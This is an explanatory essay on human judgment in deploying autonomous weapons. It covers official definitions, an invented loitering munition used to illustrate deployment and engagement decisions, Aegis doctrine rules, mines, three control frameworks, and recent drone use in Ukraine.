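# Human Judgment in Deploying Autonomous Weapons and the Decisions the Weapons Make Afterwards

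## Autonomous weapons and the two points of decision

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Examples include the guns on many navies' ships that shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, and a small unmanned aircraft, sold by an Israeli company, that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. Not every autonomous weapon uses artificial intelligence, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), and not every military drone is autonomous, since a person may do all the targeting for a remotely operated one.

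People still make a large decision about an autonomous weapon before it attacks anything. In this deployment decision, they choose whether to use the weapon in a particular circumstance and, if so, fix its settings: the types of target it may attack, the area, the duration, the operating mode, the firing threshold and the number of shots. The weapon then makes the engagement decision, which is the selection and attack of a specific target. This is a decision only in a loose sense. A computer compares sensor readings with a target profile, the set of readings treated as marking a target, and the weapon attacks if the match is good enough. Activation comes between the two decisions and is the moment after which the weapon can attack without a further human command.

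### Definitions

The definition in the opening sentence follows, nearly word for word, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It also defines two other categories.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is designed to let operators stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. It is still autonomous because it can fire without human approval.

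A semi-autonomous weapon system is supposed to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer the missile at the end of its flight, as long as the operator chooses what to attack.

So a lot hangs on what counts as selecting a target. For the department, a specific target group is a discrete set of things, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flight of aircraft. A general class of target doesn't qualify, and neither does a particular model of tank. An officer who orders an attack on "those four tanks by the bridge" has selected targets. An officer who orders an attack on "any tank of that model in the valley" hasn't, and a weapon that can carry out the second order by itself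 is autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, makes the point that these categories rest on the operator's role and not on how advanced the technology is. A fairly simple device can be autonomous, then, while a missile full of clever software is only semi-autonomous. (Land mines, which also go off with nobody deciding at that moment, fall outside the directive altogether.)

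These are one country's definitions, and they may change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated directive to account for advances in AI, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

No definition is internationally agreed. The closest comes from a UN expert group that works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft of that December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no operator intervening in those tasks. Read strictly, this is narrower than the American wording, because the weapon must also identify the target by itself. The practical difference may be small, because the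 US department already treats selection as a kind of identification. One clause of the draft bears directly on the two decisions. It says a weapon isn't excluded merely because a human operator set the parameters of its targets, which means that setting parameters doesn't amount to selecting a target.

The group adopted its final, nonbinding report in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) confirms that the report kept a characterization of these weapons. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign Stop Killer Robots, complained that states had weakened the text in the last hours. In November, the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument but did not settle its legal nature, according to News' *UN sees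 progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Even the informal terms vary in meaning. Writers often classify weapons by whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The Congressional Research Service uses "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, while *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on the subject, uses "on the loop" for them. Asking what a person last decided about a given weapon, and what that decision left open, is safer than relying on these labels.

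### From planning to engagement

An attack with an autonomous weapon begins well before launch. Planners study an area and assess which enemy forces and civilians are there. They consider whether this weapon, another weapon, or none suits the job. If they choose the autonomous weapon, they decide on its settings, a commander approves, and a crew launches the weapon or switches it on, which completes the deployment decision.

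After activation, the weapon searches for a target by comparing sensor readings with the target profile, and it attacks when something matches closely enough. If nothing matches, it keeps searching until time or fuel runs out or the operator stops it. According to A News, the person who activated the weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Using such a weapon means accepting this uncertainty, since someone who knew all three could have used an ordinary guided missile.

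The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), this doesn't call for manual control. A person has to assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. Other governments haven't all settled whether that is enough. The chair of the UN group asked delegations whether people can exercise judgment and control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target. The chair's list of questions appears in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

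Three existing kinds of weapon show how much the last human decision can vary.

A guided missile counts as semi-autonomous when a person has chosen its target, such as a tank the crew has seen, even though it may then steer itself the whole way with no means of calling it back. This holds at any distance. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, points out that cruise missiles fly very long routes to targets that a human chain of command has identified, selected and approved. Classification is harder when a missile's seeker, the sensor that guides it in, locks on to something only after launch. The US Department of Defense classes such missiles as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how crews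 use the missile. If a crew fired the same missile down a road in the hope that a tank would turn up, it would be hard to tell from an autonomous weapon.

When a ship's air-defence gun is in automatic mode, nobody aboard picks the missile it shoots at. The US Navy has described its Phalanx gun, in a passage that Saxon quotes, as carrying out its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. The officers decide to put the gun into automatic mode and leave it there, perhaps for hours, because they judge that anything fast and inbound is probably hostile. They can watch it and switch it off, but incoming missiles leave very little time to react, which is why navies automated the job. *Warfare* says that a person's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". Saxon cites an estimate from 2015 that at least thirty countries had supervised autonomous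 defences of this general type.

Human involvement ends earlier with Harpy, a loitering munition that Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) builds to destroy air-defence radars. A loitering munition is a cross between a drone and a missile that flies around an area until it finds something to attack, then crashes into it. Harpy finds radars by detecting their emissions. A crew launches it from land or from a ship, and IAI advertises that it needs no prior intelligence on the target's location. In Saxon's analysis, the last human decision is to launch the weapon, which isn't a judgment about a target.

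IAI hasn't always described Harpy that way. In June 2015 a company representative told Saxon by email that there is always a "man-in-the-loop" in target acquisition and that the loitering mode doesn't exist in current systems. Saxon contrasted this with the company's own publicity, in which Harpy loiters for many hours, detecting and attacking radars as they emit. A decade later IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure, describes it as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". Sales copy can be imprecise, and a manufacturer has reasons to exaggerate. Still, if a weapon is launched without a known target location, either the weapon or a person using a radio link must find the target, and a radio link fits badly with the brochure's "fire and forget". It seems fair to treat Harpy as autonomous. "Fire and forget" is also the stock phrase for the semi-autonomous missiles above, since it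 means that the crew can leave after launch, whether a person or the weapon chose the target.

A designer could have left more control with the operator. IAI's later Mini Harpy also locks on to radars, but Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the company says operators keep control up to the last moment and can call off an attack at any stage.

### A notional munition

Public information about Harpy is limited, so this section uses an invented weapon whose workings can be described in full. It is a loitering munition that searches a defined area for air-defence vehicles, which are trucks and tracked carriers with missile launchers or radars on top. It carries one warhead and can attack only once.

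Before launch, planners draw a box on a map to mark the munition's search area. They set how long it may search, which vehicle types it may attack, and a firing threshold, the score at which it treats a vehicle as a target. The munition flies to the box and becomes active as it crosses the edge. It photographs each vehicle it passes, and its computer scores how well the picture matches the target profile. It dives at the first vehicle whose score reaches the threshold. If time runs out first, it disarms itself and comes down. In the basic version, nobody can recall the munition after launch, so the last human decision comes while it is still on its launch rail, some minutes before it becomes active.

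This weapon is autonomous under the American definition because "air-defence vehicles in the box" describes a class of target rather than particular vehicles. If a scout had found three launchers parked in a quarry, and the crew had sent the same munition there, its hardware unchanged, with good reason to think nothing else would be in view, the case would be much closer to the homing missile.

### Four kinds of mistake

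People and the munition can go wrong in different ways.

A *mistaken deployment* is one in which the weapon should not have been used in that place or with those settings. For example, planners might draw the search area around a town on market day, or set the target-recognition threshold so low that any large truck counts as a target. Even if no trucks happen to be there and no one is harmed, the deployment is still a mistake.

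A *mistaken withholding* is the opposite error of not using the weapon when its use would have been justified. For example, the launchers stand alone on an empty plain, but the commander has read about an accident elsewhere and does not launch the munition. The next day, the launchers shoot down a transport aircraft. People notice these errors less because no wreckage connects them to the weapon.

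A *mistaken engagement* is an attack by the weapon on a person or object that was not a lawful and intended target. For example, the munition might dive at a mobile crane whose raised boom looks like a launcher from above. The US Department of Defense uses a similar term, "unintended engagement", for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, and for unacceptable collateral damage. The two terms only partly overlap. If the munition hits the right launcher and the blast kills a family next door, the engagement was not mistaken in this sense, though the decision to send the munition there may well have been a mistake.

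A *missed target* is a lawful and intended target that is not attacked, either because the weapon failed to engage it or because nobody sent the weapon. The munition may pass over a launcher under a camouflage net and score it just below the threshold for attack. Or the launcher may survive because the cautious commander on the plain never sent the munition, in which case the missed target results from the commander's mistaken withholding.

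Missed targets matter because a weapon could avoid hitting the wrong target by never firing. The department says in its definition of failure that minimizing failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Any setting that makes the munition less likely to attack cranes is liable to make it less likely to attack launchers too.

The same definition also makes the two decisions easy to confuse, because the department lists human error and unanticipated battlefield situations under "failure" alongside malfunctions, coding errors, jamming and decoys. That list is sensible for an organisation that wants fewer accidents of every kind, but less helpful for working out whose decision went wrong.

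Suppose the munition has destroyed the crane. Investigators might find that the weapon worked as designed: the camera was clear, the computer scored the picture as intended, and the score passed the threshold the planners had chosen. But the search area contained a building site, so the people to question are those who chose the area. Suppose instead that the planners had chosen a stretch of desert where careful reconnaissance had found only enemy launchers, but a faulty navigation unit carried the munition ten kilometres outside it, where it hit a crane. New rules about where to send the munition would not have prevented this accident, although they might have prevented the first strike, which a better navigation unit could not have done.

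## What a human decides when deploying an autonomous weapon

By the time a commander considers launching the notional munition described above, other people have settled much of what it will do, and the commander decides what they left open. Engineers chose its camera and wrote the software that scores each vehicle. A procurement office bought the basic version, which nobody can recall after launch.

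### What designers and buyers have already fixed

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), uses a UN scheme that divides a weapon's life into phases. Study, development and acquisition come first. The deployment phase then runs from training the crew to planning the mission, which includes choosing the weapon's settings. The use phase begins when the weapon is activated.

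Official terms vary, and a "decision to deploy" does not always include choosing the weapon's settings. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) summarises Australia's account of its own controls, in which the "decision to deploy" needs government approval and covers assembling and certifying the force. A later "decision to employ" covers targeting permissions, operating parameters and rules of engagement.

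The early phases matter because a commander can set only the limits that the designer made it possible to set. But the ICRC, cited by Boulanin and colleagues, holds that control at the development stage alone won't be enough, because real battlefields vary too much. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review each new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Such a review can rule out using the munition near towns, but it can't establish whether the farmers have left a particular valley by the day of an attack.

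Designers leave more decisions to the crew in some weapons than in others. Scharre's *Army of None* compares two American air-defence systems. Crews of the Navy's Aegis warships write many of the system's rules themselves. Crews of the Army's Patriot missile batteries in 2003 could choose from a handful of operating modes, whose rules designers had written years earlier. A Patriot officer who switched on an automatic mode was therefore relying on many of the designers' judgments, which the officer may not have fully understood.

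If a weapon's software kept learning after activation, it would be harder to separate the commander's decisions from the weapon's, because the weapon would change how it picks targets after the commander had approved its settings. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that anyone could predict such a weapon's effects well enough to limit them as the law requires.

### The choices one by one

To decide whether to use an autonomous weapon, a commander has to compare it with the alternatives, including not acting, and know what autonomy adds in the case at hand. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, proposes that units write the reason for using autonomy into their orders, such as poor communications, a lack of air support or a unit in a desperate situation. If no such reason applies, a guided missile aimed at a known vehicle will often be enough, with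 less uncertainty about the outcome.

Commanders can also be too reluctant to use an autonomous weapon. In the 1980s the US Navy developed an anti-ship version of its Tomahawk missile that flew towards a ship beyond the horizon and then searched for it by radar. The missile's whole advantage was that a commander could fire it without clearly knowing where the ship was, but the Navy never used it against an enemy. Scharre, whom Deveraux quotes, argues that commanders hesitate to use an expensive weapon unless they clearly know where the target is.

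A **target profile** may use heat, weight, speed, radio emissions or a camera image. To choose one, the commander has to know what else in the area would produce the same readings, and whether a match will still be a lawful target when the weapon finds it. According to Boulanin and colleagues, it is fairly safe to assume that warships and incoming missiles will be, because they are military by nature. A house is a military objective only while the enemy uses it, and it looks the same from above after they leave. The assumption is less safe still for people, since a soldier can surrender between activation and attack. A poorly chosen profile causes a weapon in perfect working order to attack the wrong targets, or to miss real ones if the profile is too narrow.

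The commander needs to know who and what is inside the **area**, and how recently anyone checked. Planners may need two boundaries. In one of Deveraux's scenarios, a swarm of defensive drones has one zone in which it may fly and another in which it may scan and attack. This lets a weapon cross a village without searching for targets there. Within the attack zone, planners may be able to mark schools, hospitals and other places as off limits. The decision is easiest when the whole area is a military objective. In 2018, the United States gave the UN experts the example of an enemy headquarters complex, and compared using an autonomous weapon there to artillery fire. A carelessly drawn area may instead include a building site with a crane.

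The **duration** determines how long the commander's information has to stay true. A road that is empty at three in the morning may be full of buses by seven. If planners double both sides of the munition's search box and quadruple its search time, they have sixteen times as many square-kilometre-minutes to vouch for. Partly because of this problem, the Pentagon never fielded its Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small munition that searched for vehicles on the ground, even though it passed its tests. According to Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense whom Deveraux quotes, leaders feared unintended engagements, especially as searches grew wider or longer. But if the search is too short, the munition may run out of time while the launcher is still in its shed.

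The **operating mode** determines what a person must or can still do after activation. Before choosing one, the commander needs to know whether the radio link will survive jamming and whether anyone will have time to react. There must also be enough people. Boulanin and colleagues report a rule of thumb from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1

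The rule calls for one person per drone, one per payload, and a safety officer, so one drone with one payload needs three people and twenty such drones need forty-one. If a commander puts twenty drones in a supervised mode but assigns only two operators, the supervision is mostly nominal. If the commander instead requires a human to approve every shot and the enemy is jamming the communications link, the drones may never fire.

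To choose a **firing threshold**, a commander needs some idea of what the weapon's confidence scores mean in the conditions where it will be used. Devitt describes a ground robot that reports 95% confidence that it is looking at an enemy truck. The figure measures how well the object fits the robot's model of a truck. In fog the robot may mistake every vehicle for a truck, and an enemy may have put out cardboard wheels to fool it. So the commander needs test results from similar conditions, including tests against deception. A lower threshold makes the weapon more likely to attack things that only resemble targets, while a higher one lets more targets escape, so the choice also depends on the situation. Deveraux would require a lot of certainty for a planned attack where civilians may be present, and less when the enemy is overrunning a position.

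The **number of shots** caps the damage that one deployment can do, and the commander has to know it to judge the risk to civilians. Our munition carries a single warhead, so the commander sets this number by choosing how many munitions to launch. Suppose scouts count three launchers and the commander sends eight munitions to be safe. After three munitions destroy the launchers, the other five keep searching the box, where any further match is a mistake if the scouts were right. Sending only two would leave at least one launcher intact.

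Finally, the commander sets the **conditions for aborting**. The weapon might shut down, destroy itself or fly to a chosen place if it leaves its area, runs out of time or malfunctions. The commander needs to know where it would come down and whether it can detect these problems. In the earlier example, a faulty navigation unit carried the munition ten kilometres out of its box. An abort rule that relied on the same unit would not have helped, because the unit still showed the munition inside the box. Deveraux reads the American directive as requiring a weapon that can't finish its job within its limits to get new instructions from a person, or else to destroy itself or return to base. This will burden forces with bad communications, since their weapons will often abort.

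### Rules written in advance on Aegis ships

Aegis connects a warship's radar to its weapons through a central computer, and more than eighty US Navy ships carry it. Their crews hold planning meetings months in advance, because a captain can't call one once missiles are on their way. This account is Scharre's, based on a visit to the Navy's training centre for Aegis crews and interviews with its commander, Captain Pete Galluch.

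The crew's rules take the form of small programs, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. A statement specifies a kind of threat and how much of the engagement the computer handles. There are four levels:

- *Manual*: a person directs each engagement.
- *Semi-Auto*: the computer does part of the work of preparing the shot, and a person decides whether to fire.
- *Auto SM*: the computer does more of the preparation, but a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship.
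- *Auto-Special*: the computer fires at anything that meets the statement's criteria, unless a person stops it.

Only the last of these makes Aegis an autonomous weapon. The crew can mix levels, for example by using Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning.

The officers and senior sailors who work with Aegis begin drafting these statements months before the ship leaves port. They consider the expected missions and the intelligence on the region, so a ship bound for the Persian Gulf may carry different rules from one bound for the western Pacific. The captain approves the statements. When the ship arrives, the crew activates them with the weapons disabled to see whether any local traffic would trigger them. This is safe because a key called the Fire Inhibit Switch, in its red position, prevents electricity from reaching the launchers.

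Only the captain may activate the statements. The captain can pass this authority to the officer on watch, but only in written orders.

People therefore make most of the judgments slowly and in advance, then put them into effect in seconds. Galluch told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, provided that he had it tested and ready. He would reserve Auto-Special for an attack too large for his crew to handle. In a simulated engagement, a manual shot took under a minute and an Auto-Special shot took a few seconds. Even in Auto-Special, the officer kept the key at red until Galluch ordered it turned, and turned it back as soon as the missile had launched. Activating Aegis, in the sense used here, requires both activating the doctrine statement and turning the key. While the key is at red, the system is not active, whatever its mode, because a person must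 still act before it can fire.

Scharre describes the statements as a way to capture the captain's intent. That seems right for situations that the captain and crew foresaw. But a statement that they approved in March applies in August to anything that meets its criteria, including things that nobody thought about in March. The test on arrival catches some of these cases, though only those present that day. It also matters that Scharre watched a drill in a simulator under an officer with long experience of Aegis. It shows how the Navy means crews to use the system, which is weaker evidence about a tired crew in a real battle. (An Aegis ship did shoot down an airliner in 1988, but on its captain's direct order.)

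### Mines and decisions that outlast their makers

With mines, a human's decision can take effect much later. *US Navy Mines*, a public U.S. Navy fact sheet, describes a sea mine as a self-contained explosive device for destroying ships, submarines and other vessels. Navies use mines to close off stretches of sea or steer an enemy into particular areas.

Whoever lays a naval mine makes several of the choices above. They pick the spot and may pick what sets the mine off, such as the sound of a propeller, a ship's magnetic field or the change in water pressure as a ship passes. A clock can delay arming, by eight minutes to ten days on some American air-dropped mines. A ship counter can make the mine ignore a fixed number of ships. If planners set the counter to let four ships pass, they have in effect decided to attack the fifth, whichever ship that is. The U.S. Navy's *Mine Warfare* (1996),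 a manual for commanders and their staffs, lists ship counters and delayed arming as ways to defeat an enemy's countermeasures, such as minesweeping, and not as ways to spare neutral shipping.

Traditional sea mines can't tell friendly ships from hostile ones, and they stay dangerous until they disable themselves or somebody clears them. In some minefields, though, the mines only send a signal to shore, where a person decides whether to set them off. Land mines can kill people decades after the war they were laid for. The officer who placed them may have judged correctly that only enemy soldiers would cross that field in the following month, but the mines couldn't be set to deactivate when the month ended. Armies have tried to compensate with fences and warning signs. Boulanin and colleagues note that these failed to protect civilians, and in 1997 many states agreed to ban anti-personnel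 mines.

Some mines are more selective. During the Cold War the US Navy had the Mark 60 CAPTOR, a torpedo in a capsule that lay on the seabed, listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. The Navy used it to block Soviet submarines from the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Its designers largely determined which vessels it would attack, and the planners chose where to place it.

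Deveraux treats mines as a precedent, because armed forces have long accepted weapons that strike at a time no human chose, on the grounds that humans designed the trigger and picked the place. Scharre objects to classing mines with autonomous weapons, because mines can't move around and look for targets. Deveraux replies that this objection focuses on the device, when what matters is what people decided beforehand. The reply is fair, but the precedent is less reassuring than it seems, because many governments gave up anti-personnel mines after concluding that careful placement was not enough.

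### What three frameworks ask of a commander

Boulanin and colleagues propose three kinds of control to compensate for the user's uncertainty about what the weapon will strike, where and when. The first is control over the weapon's parameters, which covers most of the settings above. The second is control over the environment, such as keeping civilian ships out of a zone or using the weapon only where there are no civilians. The third is human–machine interaction, which lets someone supervise the weapon and step in.

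They expect that a commander will usually need all three, and that one can make up for weakness in another. If the enemy can jam the link to a drone, for instance, the commander should narrow the drone's target profile and tighten its abort rules. The commander must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in that place and exercise real judgment over the specific attack.

Boulanin and colleagues also say that an attack legally begins when the weapon is activated, because from then on anyone or anything in the area that fits the profile is in danger. Some lawyers say that it begins later, when the weapon detects or selects a target. If Boulanin and colleagues are right, a commander must be able to justify the munition's whole search, over the entire box and for the full time, which is a much larger task than justifying only its final dive.

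At the 2019 workshop that produced the framework, some experts thought that better technology would gradually reduce the need for human control during an attack, while others thought that the law requires human judgment however good the technology gets. Both camps could accept the three kinds of control, which is a point in the framework's favour, but the agreement left the framework somewhat vague. Participants found no combination of controls that suits every situation, and "reasonable certainty" has no numerical threshold.

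Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, is more concerned with the commander's state of mind. People can't follow a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds, and they stop paying attention to an underwater drone that does nothing for weeks. Devitt proposes that they do their thinking beforehand, in simulation, with fast operations slowed down and slow ones sped up. The commander would work through many scenarios with lawyers, engineers and other specialists and then sign an "advance control directive". Among other things, the document would contain:

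- a description of the system and its weaknesses
- the conditions and missions that it covers
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- legal obligations and lines of responsibility
- safety procedures, and plans for recovering a damaged system
- the records that the system must keep for later review

A commander who signs off on a deployment must know when the system will halt, be able to reason about probabilities, and have received all the relevant facts. On Devitt's account, a commander whose staff withheld information couldn't be fully responsible for the result. The planning must also cover inaction, such as whether an unmanned vessel should stay hidden or reveal its position to help people on a stranded boat.

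The idea comes from medicine, where patients write advance care directives about the treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Devitt acknowledges that these have often worked badly, since illness is hard to predict and even careful conversations fail to cover what happens. Devitt's answer is that a machine can have a small set of permitted actions and won't change its mind. But this helps only if the directive was good. A doctor or relative can notice when a patient's directive doesn't fit the case, whereas a munition carries out its directive without anyone making that check. The people in the search box also haven't consented to the directive, as a patient has.

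Deveraux writes for an army that expects to use autonomous weapons soon and finds its policy on them unhelpful. The word "appropriate" appears nearly two dozen times in the American directive, but a commander can't learn from the directive what to do before a launch. Deveraux proposes filling this gap with guidance based on four "pillars".

*Certification* means the people who plan and operate these missions must pass a course with evaluated simulations, and one organisation is responsible for the training. *Authority* means policy sets which commanders may release which weapons. Deveraux warns against reserving this authority for the highest levels of command, which would make a tactical tool too hard to use. A division might control weapons that search for targets deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion controls less contentious ones.

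*Restrictions* include general bans and, more importantly, a checklist for each mission. The staff would set flight paths, attack areas and how long a weapon may go without human contact. They would refine the permitted targets for each phase of the operation and state why the situation calls for an autonomous weapon. *Accountability* means reporting and investigating what goes wrong, perhaps with a database of mishaps like the one for military aviation.

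Deveraux holds that a commander has exercised the appropriate judgment if a trained and certified staff plans a lawful attack in this way.

The three frameworks overlap a good deal, and a commander could follow all of them, but they can give different answers about the same launch. Suppose the munition that nobody can recall is to be launched into a valley with a few working farms while the enemy is jamming all radio. Boulanin and colleagues hold that people need to be able to supervise the weapon in all but the most static and predictable settings, so this launch looks very hard to justify. Deveraux counts bad communications among the reasons to use an autonomous weapon, and would leave the decision to a certified staff and a commander with the right authority. Devitt would want to see the directive, and especially whether anyone had simulated the valley with farmers in it.

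### A minefield in the air

One of Deveraux's scenarios shows how the four pillars would work. An army wants to cut a road that the enemy must use to bring up fuel and ammunition. It sends loitering munitions to watch the road and attack supply convoys. Unlike ordinary mines, they can move to another task later, and operators who still have a link can switch them off to let friendly or neutral traffic through.

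Certified operators in the headquarters that plans the mission monitor the munitions when they can. If distance or jamming prevents this, the munitions continue without supervision. A published order gives the commander authority to set up the minefield. Since the road runs deep in enemy territory, that commander might be at division level or above. The operators confine the munitions to the road and to a period that fits the army's own offensive. They also set a target profile. Deveraux suggests letting the munitions attack groups of three or more vehicles, or a bulk fuel carrier.

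The profile's weakness is that it would also fit civilian vehicles, such as three aid lorries, three buses of refugees or a tanker taking diesel to a hospital. Deveraux suggests elsewhere that policy could forbid attacks on wheeled military vehicles that are easy to confuse with civilian ones, but such vehicles probably make up much of a supply convoy. Another version of the aerial minefield avoids most of this problem by attacking only armoured or tracked vehicles, but it would let ordinary fuel lorries through.

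To use the convoy profile responsibly, the commander would need good evidence that civilians had stopped using the road, and some way of learning if they came back. Boulanin and colleagues would call this control over the environment. Deveraux's sample checklist doesn't specifically cover this kind of control, although Deveraux presents the checklist as a starting point.

Accountability is also harder here than in most operations. Deveraux acknowledges that a munition could strike without anyone in the headquarters knowing, and proposes sending reconnaissance afterwards and keeping a digital record of every munition, including those that found nothing. Reconnaissance can confirm that three vehicles burned, but it may not establish what they were carrying. Investigators would also need the images the munition acted on, which it would have to transmit before it hit.

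## What the weapon decides after activation

Once active, the notional munition repeats a short sequence of steps over each stretch of ground, and people have set part of every step beforehand.

### From the edge of the box to the dive

The munition's camera first photographs the ground. Engineers chose the camera, and planners chose the search area and the time, but the pictures depend on what is below. The attack can't depend on information the camera is unable to record, such as whether a truck's driver is a farmer or whether a launcher's crew has just surrendered by radio.

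The software then searches each picture for patches that may contain a vehicle. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of target recognition in radar images, separates this stage, called detection, from classification, which identifies the kind of object. A launcher that the software fails to detect never gets a score, so planners can't make the weapon attack it by lowering the firing threshold.

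Next, the software compares each detected vehicle with the target profile and produces a score, perhaps 0.91 for a vehicle that closely resembles a launcher. Engineers decided how the software would calculate scores and planners decided which vehicle types to include, but nobody decided this particular vehicle's score, which is most of what the machine contributes to the engagement decision.

To apply the threshold, the munition only has to compare it with a vehicle's score. If the planners set the threshold at 0.85, the munition attacks a vehicle that scores 0.91 and flies past one that scores 0.84.

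The munition also needs a rule for choosing among candidates. Ours attacks the first vehicle to reach the threshold, so its choice can depend on the order in which it passes over them. If a crane scores 0.86 in the fourth minute, the munition destroys itself attacking the crane and never photographs a launcher that would have scored 0.97 in the ninth. The designers could have made it survey the whole box and return to the highest-scoring vehicle, but that would burn more fuel, and the launcher might drive away in the meantime. Some weapons check more than an object's type. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, identifies an object by radar and then, according to *Warfare*, uses facts such as direction and speed to determine whether the object is worth engaging.

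Finally, the munition dives, keeping the vehicle in the centre of its image. The designers decided whether it would keep checking the score during the dive and whether it could break off. If it can't break off, it will continue the attack even if a bus pulls up beside the vehicle.

### Drones in Ukraine

Many Ukrainian drones automate only the end of this sequence, with a function called target lock. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described it in an interview summarised in HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The operator finds a target on the video feed, selects it and marks it for the guidance software, which then tracks it. If Russian jamming cuts the link, the drone carries on towards the target.

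Target lock is useful because operators often lose the signal just before impact, whether from jamming or other causes. The Hornet attack drone, for example, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can break the connection. Another company, The Fourth Law, sells a target-lock module that fits several models of drone.

This kind of drone is semi-autonomous under the American definition because a person chose the target. Its software can still make mistakes, such as losing a truck behind some trees and picking up a different one on the other side, but it has only seconds to do so and little ground to search. In UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, Zhluktenko says that the systems now on the battlefield largely keep a human in the loop.

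Some operations are harder to classify. In June 2025 Ukraine used lorries to smuggle drones close to Russian air bases, then attacked the aircraft there. Ukraine said that some drones used AI to continue along a planned route after losing their signal, and that their warheads activated automatically on detecting targets, as UNIAN also reports. Whether those drones were autonomous depends on whether planners had assigned each one a particular aircraft.

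Russia seems to have gone further in letting a drone choose its target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts believe operators program one type of small Russian drone to fly to a place like a petrol station, where its software picks the final target, such as a propane tank. On 6 July 2026 one of these drones killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front, without reaching its target. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

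The evidence that the software chose the target is good but not conclusive. The drones had no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the half-dozen in the group was transmitting. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that this alone wouldn't prove much, because a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route. The stronger evidence comes from an unencrypted computer on board. Ukrainian experts found images of the terrain on it, along with code that they said showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. All of this evidence comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw the same type of computer in two other drones, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article.

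If the account is right, the deaths happened because the drone failed in flight, not because it misidentified its target. Even perfect target recognition would have helped very little, because the people who sent the drone had chosen to attack propane tanks at a petrol station in a city, and it would have blown them up if it had worked as intended.

Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukraine, too, had tested its own autonomous targeting system, against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware also reports that Ukrainian quadcopters operating in autonomous mode killed Russian soldiers as early as 2024.

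### In what sense the weapon decides

Rzeczpospolita quotes two men on the drone used in the Zaporizhzhia strike, and they disagree less than it might seem. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said after the attack that machines were making the decisions to strike. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at an aviation institute in Kharkiv, called the drone a pre-programmed tool, trained in virtual reality to track particular objects.

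Kushnikov is right about how the weapon works. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that the software compares camera images with examples uploaded earlier and steers towards a match, without understanding the situation as an operator does. *Warfare* also classes today's autonomous weapons as tools, because none of them has anything like moral agency. But a tool can still make a choice that no person has made. The operators who sent the drone to the petrol station had not chosen one of the tanks, so the software did. In that limited sense the weapon decides, but calling this a decision doesn't make the weapon responsible for the result.

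How much control people give up by letting a weapon choose its target depends on how well they can foresee the outcome. A simple radar-hunting weapon might have a written rule to attack any transmitter whose frequency is within a given range and whose pulses repeat at a given rate. The crew doesn't know which radar the weapon will hit, but they can read the rule and work out which transmitters in the area would satisfy it. If a friendly ship nearby carries the same model of radar as the intended target, they can foresee that the weapon might attack the ship.

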